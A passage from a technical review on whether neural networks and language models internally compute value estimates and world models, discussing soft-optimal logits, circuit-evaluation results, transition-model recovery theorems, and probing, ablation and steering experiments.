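An observer can use the recovery formula to calculate that the local road is worth 1.31 minutes more to the commuter than the highway, but this doesn't show that she calculated the figure herself or took the local road because of it. If the agent is a neural network, we would have to examine its activations to learn whether it computes advantages, and examine what causes its choices to learn whether it uses them as estimates of return.

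### Value gaps in the logits

A short argument suggests that a soft-optimal network must compute the gaps too. As explained earlier, the logits z(s, a) of an exactly soft-optimal network equal its soft Q-values divided by τ, plus a number c(s) that is the same for every action in the state:

z(s, a) = Q_soft(s, a)/τ + c(s)

The difference between two logits is therefore the action gap divided by τ. Any network that reproduces the commuter's probabilities has logits 1.31 apart at the first junction, whatever its architecture and training, so the gaps are present one step before the output.

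However, c(s) is arbitrary, so the network doesn't have to represent how good the junction itself is. It doesn't have to represent a reward either, because Cao and colleagues' theorem gives a different reward for every choice of state values.

A lookup table with the entries 0 and −1.31 would also pass. Someone who had solved the commuter's problem could have written it, or a program could have copied the numbers from a record of her trips. If roadworks added five minutes to the highway drive, the entries would stay the same, because nothing in the table connects them to driving time.

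Every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward, so soft-optimality by itself can't show that an agent values anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about representation theorems, which assign a utility function and beliefs to any agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms. The paper notes that it may be possible to fit even a purely random policy this way, although acting randomly requires no knowledge of the world.

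With a KL penalty, even the gaps may be missing from the output, because the logits also include the reference model's log-probabilities. The trained network can produce these logits without computing the reference log-probabilities separately, so it need not contain any number that corresponds to the true gap.

### Choosing the best action without computing its value

A greedy agent can choose its actions without computing the gaps. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, construct a decision problem in which the best action is easy to find but its value is hard to compute. The agent receives a logic circuit with n nodes, some of which are fixed inputs of 0 or 1. It has n + 1 steps and can evaluate one node per step, but only after evaluating the nodes that feed into it. It earns a reward of 1 at any step where the output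 node already has the value 1.

If the output depends on every node, evaluating any new node whose inputs are ready is optimal. The agent can follow this rule without knowing what the circuit will output. But the value of the starting state equals the circuit's output, so computing it means working through the whole circuit. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, Feng and Zhong prove that a network with a fixed number of layers and a size polynomial in n can represent the optimal policy but not the optimal values.

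A soft-optimal agent in the same problem must do the harder computation. Suppose two inputs feed an AND gate and τ = 0.2. If both inputs are 1, the agent starts with each input 48.6% of the time and wastes its first step on the AND gate 2.8% of the time. If either input is 0, no action can earn anything, and the agent chooses each of the three nodes a third of the time. A network with the right probabilities for every setting of the inputs has therefore computed the circuit's output before its first step.

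A table could store the answers for this small circuit, but the number of possible circuits grows too fast for a table to cover large ones. Exact soft-optimality can therefore require an agent to actually compute value. Approximate soft-optimality may not require this, because almost all sequences of actions fail in a large circuit, and the two sets of probabilities are nearly identical unless the temperature is very low.

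A network may compute value estimates even if its policy is greedy. An agent trained by Q-learning, for example, may calculate a Q-value for every action and then take the action with the largest. An observer could then tell from its behaviour only which action had the largest Q-value, even though the network also computed the others.

Networks can also contain value information that their policies don't need. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes an inspector who accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The policy only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, but the value of a state also depends on how many parts are left.

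They then trained agents on 16 video games with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimator (the critic). When the actor and critic were separate networks, the actor's internal representation contained 37% more information about state values than a representation shared by both. This increase occurred because the critic's influence on training led the agent to collect observations that contained more of this information. The actor extracted about the same fraction of it as before. Finding value information in a policy network is therefore weak evidence that the policy relies on it.

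### Recovering a model of the environment

Observers can learn more about what an agent must have encoded if they can give it many different goals. An observer who doesn't know the reward can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from a single policy, because the theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that, for any transition probabilities, some reward makes that policy optimal. Richens and colleagues reverse the usual inverse problem by assuming that the observer knows the agent's goals and recovering the transition probabilities from its choices.

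Their method infers an agent's probabilities from how it bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks heavy traffic is on the highway. The observer gives it the goal of either turning left now and then meeting heavy traffic on at most k of its next 100 highway trips, or turning right now and then meeting it on more than k. The agent can't influence the traffic, so its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the probability is 20%, a good agent switches from right to left at a k of about 20 as k increases. Each choice gives only an inequality, as with any greedy agent, but varying k lets the observer estimate the probability.

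Richens and colleagues prove a bound for deterministic agents in finite, fully observed environments where every state is reachable from every other. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The observer can then recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

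For P = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is 0.06. If an agent is only good at goals about the very next state, its policy provably contains no information about the transition probabilities. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough, such as one outcome r times in a row against the other s times in a row. With these bets, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

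The extension to partially observed environments is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states even if the agent can't see them. After placing its bet, the agent can succeed by moving at random, so it only needs to know which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

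Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's Q-values instead of its choices. The observer also knows the policy and reward for each goal g. Each goal then gives one linear equation in the transition probabilities for every state and action:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) [r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)]

where the sum runs over next states. If transitions are deterministic, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because the expression in brackets is different for every next state and so shows where the action leads. If transitions are random, as many goals as there are states are enough for almost every set of rewards. One reward is not enough in general. With four or more states, some environments remain impossible to identify even from the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor.

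Letcher and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach four positions. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the recovered transition model had an error of 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at tasks such as reaching a particular velocity, which none of the original goals involved.

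In another test, one agent learned to drive a car to given positions on a hill and another learned to reach given velocities. The models recovered from the two agents differed from the true dynamics by about 0.007 but from each other by only 0.00017. Since the two models share nearly all their errors, some of their structure may come from the extraction method or the common training setup.

An observer with only a soft-optimal policy couldn't apply this method directly, because the policy doesn't supply the state values V_g. Letcher and colleagues also exclude agents that learn no Q-values. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use", so an agent could encode accurate transition probabilities and never use them to plan.

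### Value estimates in hidden layers

Researchers often look for value estimates with a probe, a small model they train to predict a quantity from a network's activations. In a soft-optimal network, a probe for advantages could succeed just by decoding the policy, since τ log π is the soft advantage. A probe for state values is more informative because the logits don't determine those values.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict a language model's average reward on a prompt. The probe's inputs were the model's hidden states for the prompt and one response, along with measures of the model's uncertainty. They trained the probe on the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting whether the response in its input was correct.

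The tests covered models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. A probe of the hidden states often estimated state value more accurately than a separately trained value network as large as the language model, although that network was not given the response. The hidden states clearly contain information about state value that the output doesn't require. But a probe can combine signs of a question's difficulty into an estimate that the model never computes.

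Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, cite the soft-optimal formula as a reason to expect value information inside language models. They looked for the chance of success under the model's current policy, which differs from the soft value. When they kept only the neurons that a trained probe weighted most heavily, fewer than 1% of a layer, those neurons together predicted success about as well as the whole layer.

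They then set these neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time, and measured its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. The table gives averages over four layers.

| Neurons set to zero (1% of a layer) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |
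| Neurons that best predict success | 20.3% |

In one layer where they also tested factual recall, removing the same neurons cut math accuracy by 38 points but changed recall scores by less than four points.

The experiment shows that these neurons matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses them as a value estimate, because removing any signal the model needs for mathematics would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues also warn that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The predictions from the neurons were only modestly accurate. Given one question the model would answer correctly and one it would get wrong, they ranked the first higher 67% of the time across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 62% for predictions from question length.

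### Changing an estimate to see whether choices follow

A more precise test would be to change the network's estimate for one action and check whether its choices change accordingly. If the network applied the softmax to its estimates, raising one of them by τ would multiply that action's probability relative to each other action by e.

Several studies suggest that the information a probe can read often has little influence on behaviour. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines language model agents that navigate a partly visible environment or shop online, and reports a mismatch between the action values encoded in their activations and the actions they choose. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent moves through a grid world described in text. Editing its hidden representations changed its action preferences much less than editing its written reasoning did,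 even though a probe could read those representations very accurately.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of steering a model, which means adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. Several of the vectors came from a probe that predicted whether the answer would be correct. None consistently changed the success rate on new questions, though the evaluations were small. This test would probably miss a value estimate even if the model used one, because raising the model's estimate of its success wouldn't in itself make it succeed more often, though it might change how the model tries to reach an answer.

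Steering can also fail because the vector that best predicts a value differs from the direction in which the activations move when that value changes, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. Suppose one neuron carries a value estimate plus some noise, and a second neuron carries the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first. Steering along the probe's vector would raise the first neuron and lower the second, whereas a rise in the estimate changes only the first. A null result with such a vector is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the estimate.

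Other interventions do change behaviour. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used steering to attach a positive or negative activation pattern to one of two otherwise meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let the model choose a zone. Its choices shifted in proportion to the steering strength, even when all the visible text was identical. The effect was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during direct preference optimization. Berg and Kaiser's result shows that an internal signal of good or bad can drive a choice, but they supplied the signal themselves, and it was not an estimate of future reward.

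In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside an agent that played Sokoban, and changed its behaviour by intervening on them. The agent learned to plan even though its designers gave it no model of the game. But a plan specifies what to do, so the agent could follow one without computing how much better it is than the alternatives.

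The most direct evidence for internal Q-values comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. They found features inside the model that closely matched temporal difference errors, which measure how much better or worse an outcome is than expected. Interventions on these features showed that the model uses them to compute Q-values.

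Those Q-values concern rewards in the model's prompt, while the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference concerns the reward from training. Finding the Q-values inside the model doesn't establish that it also computes the log-ratio.
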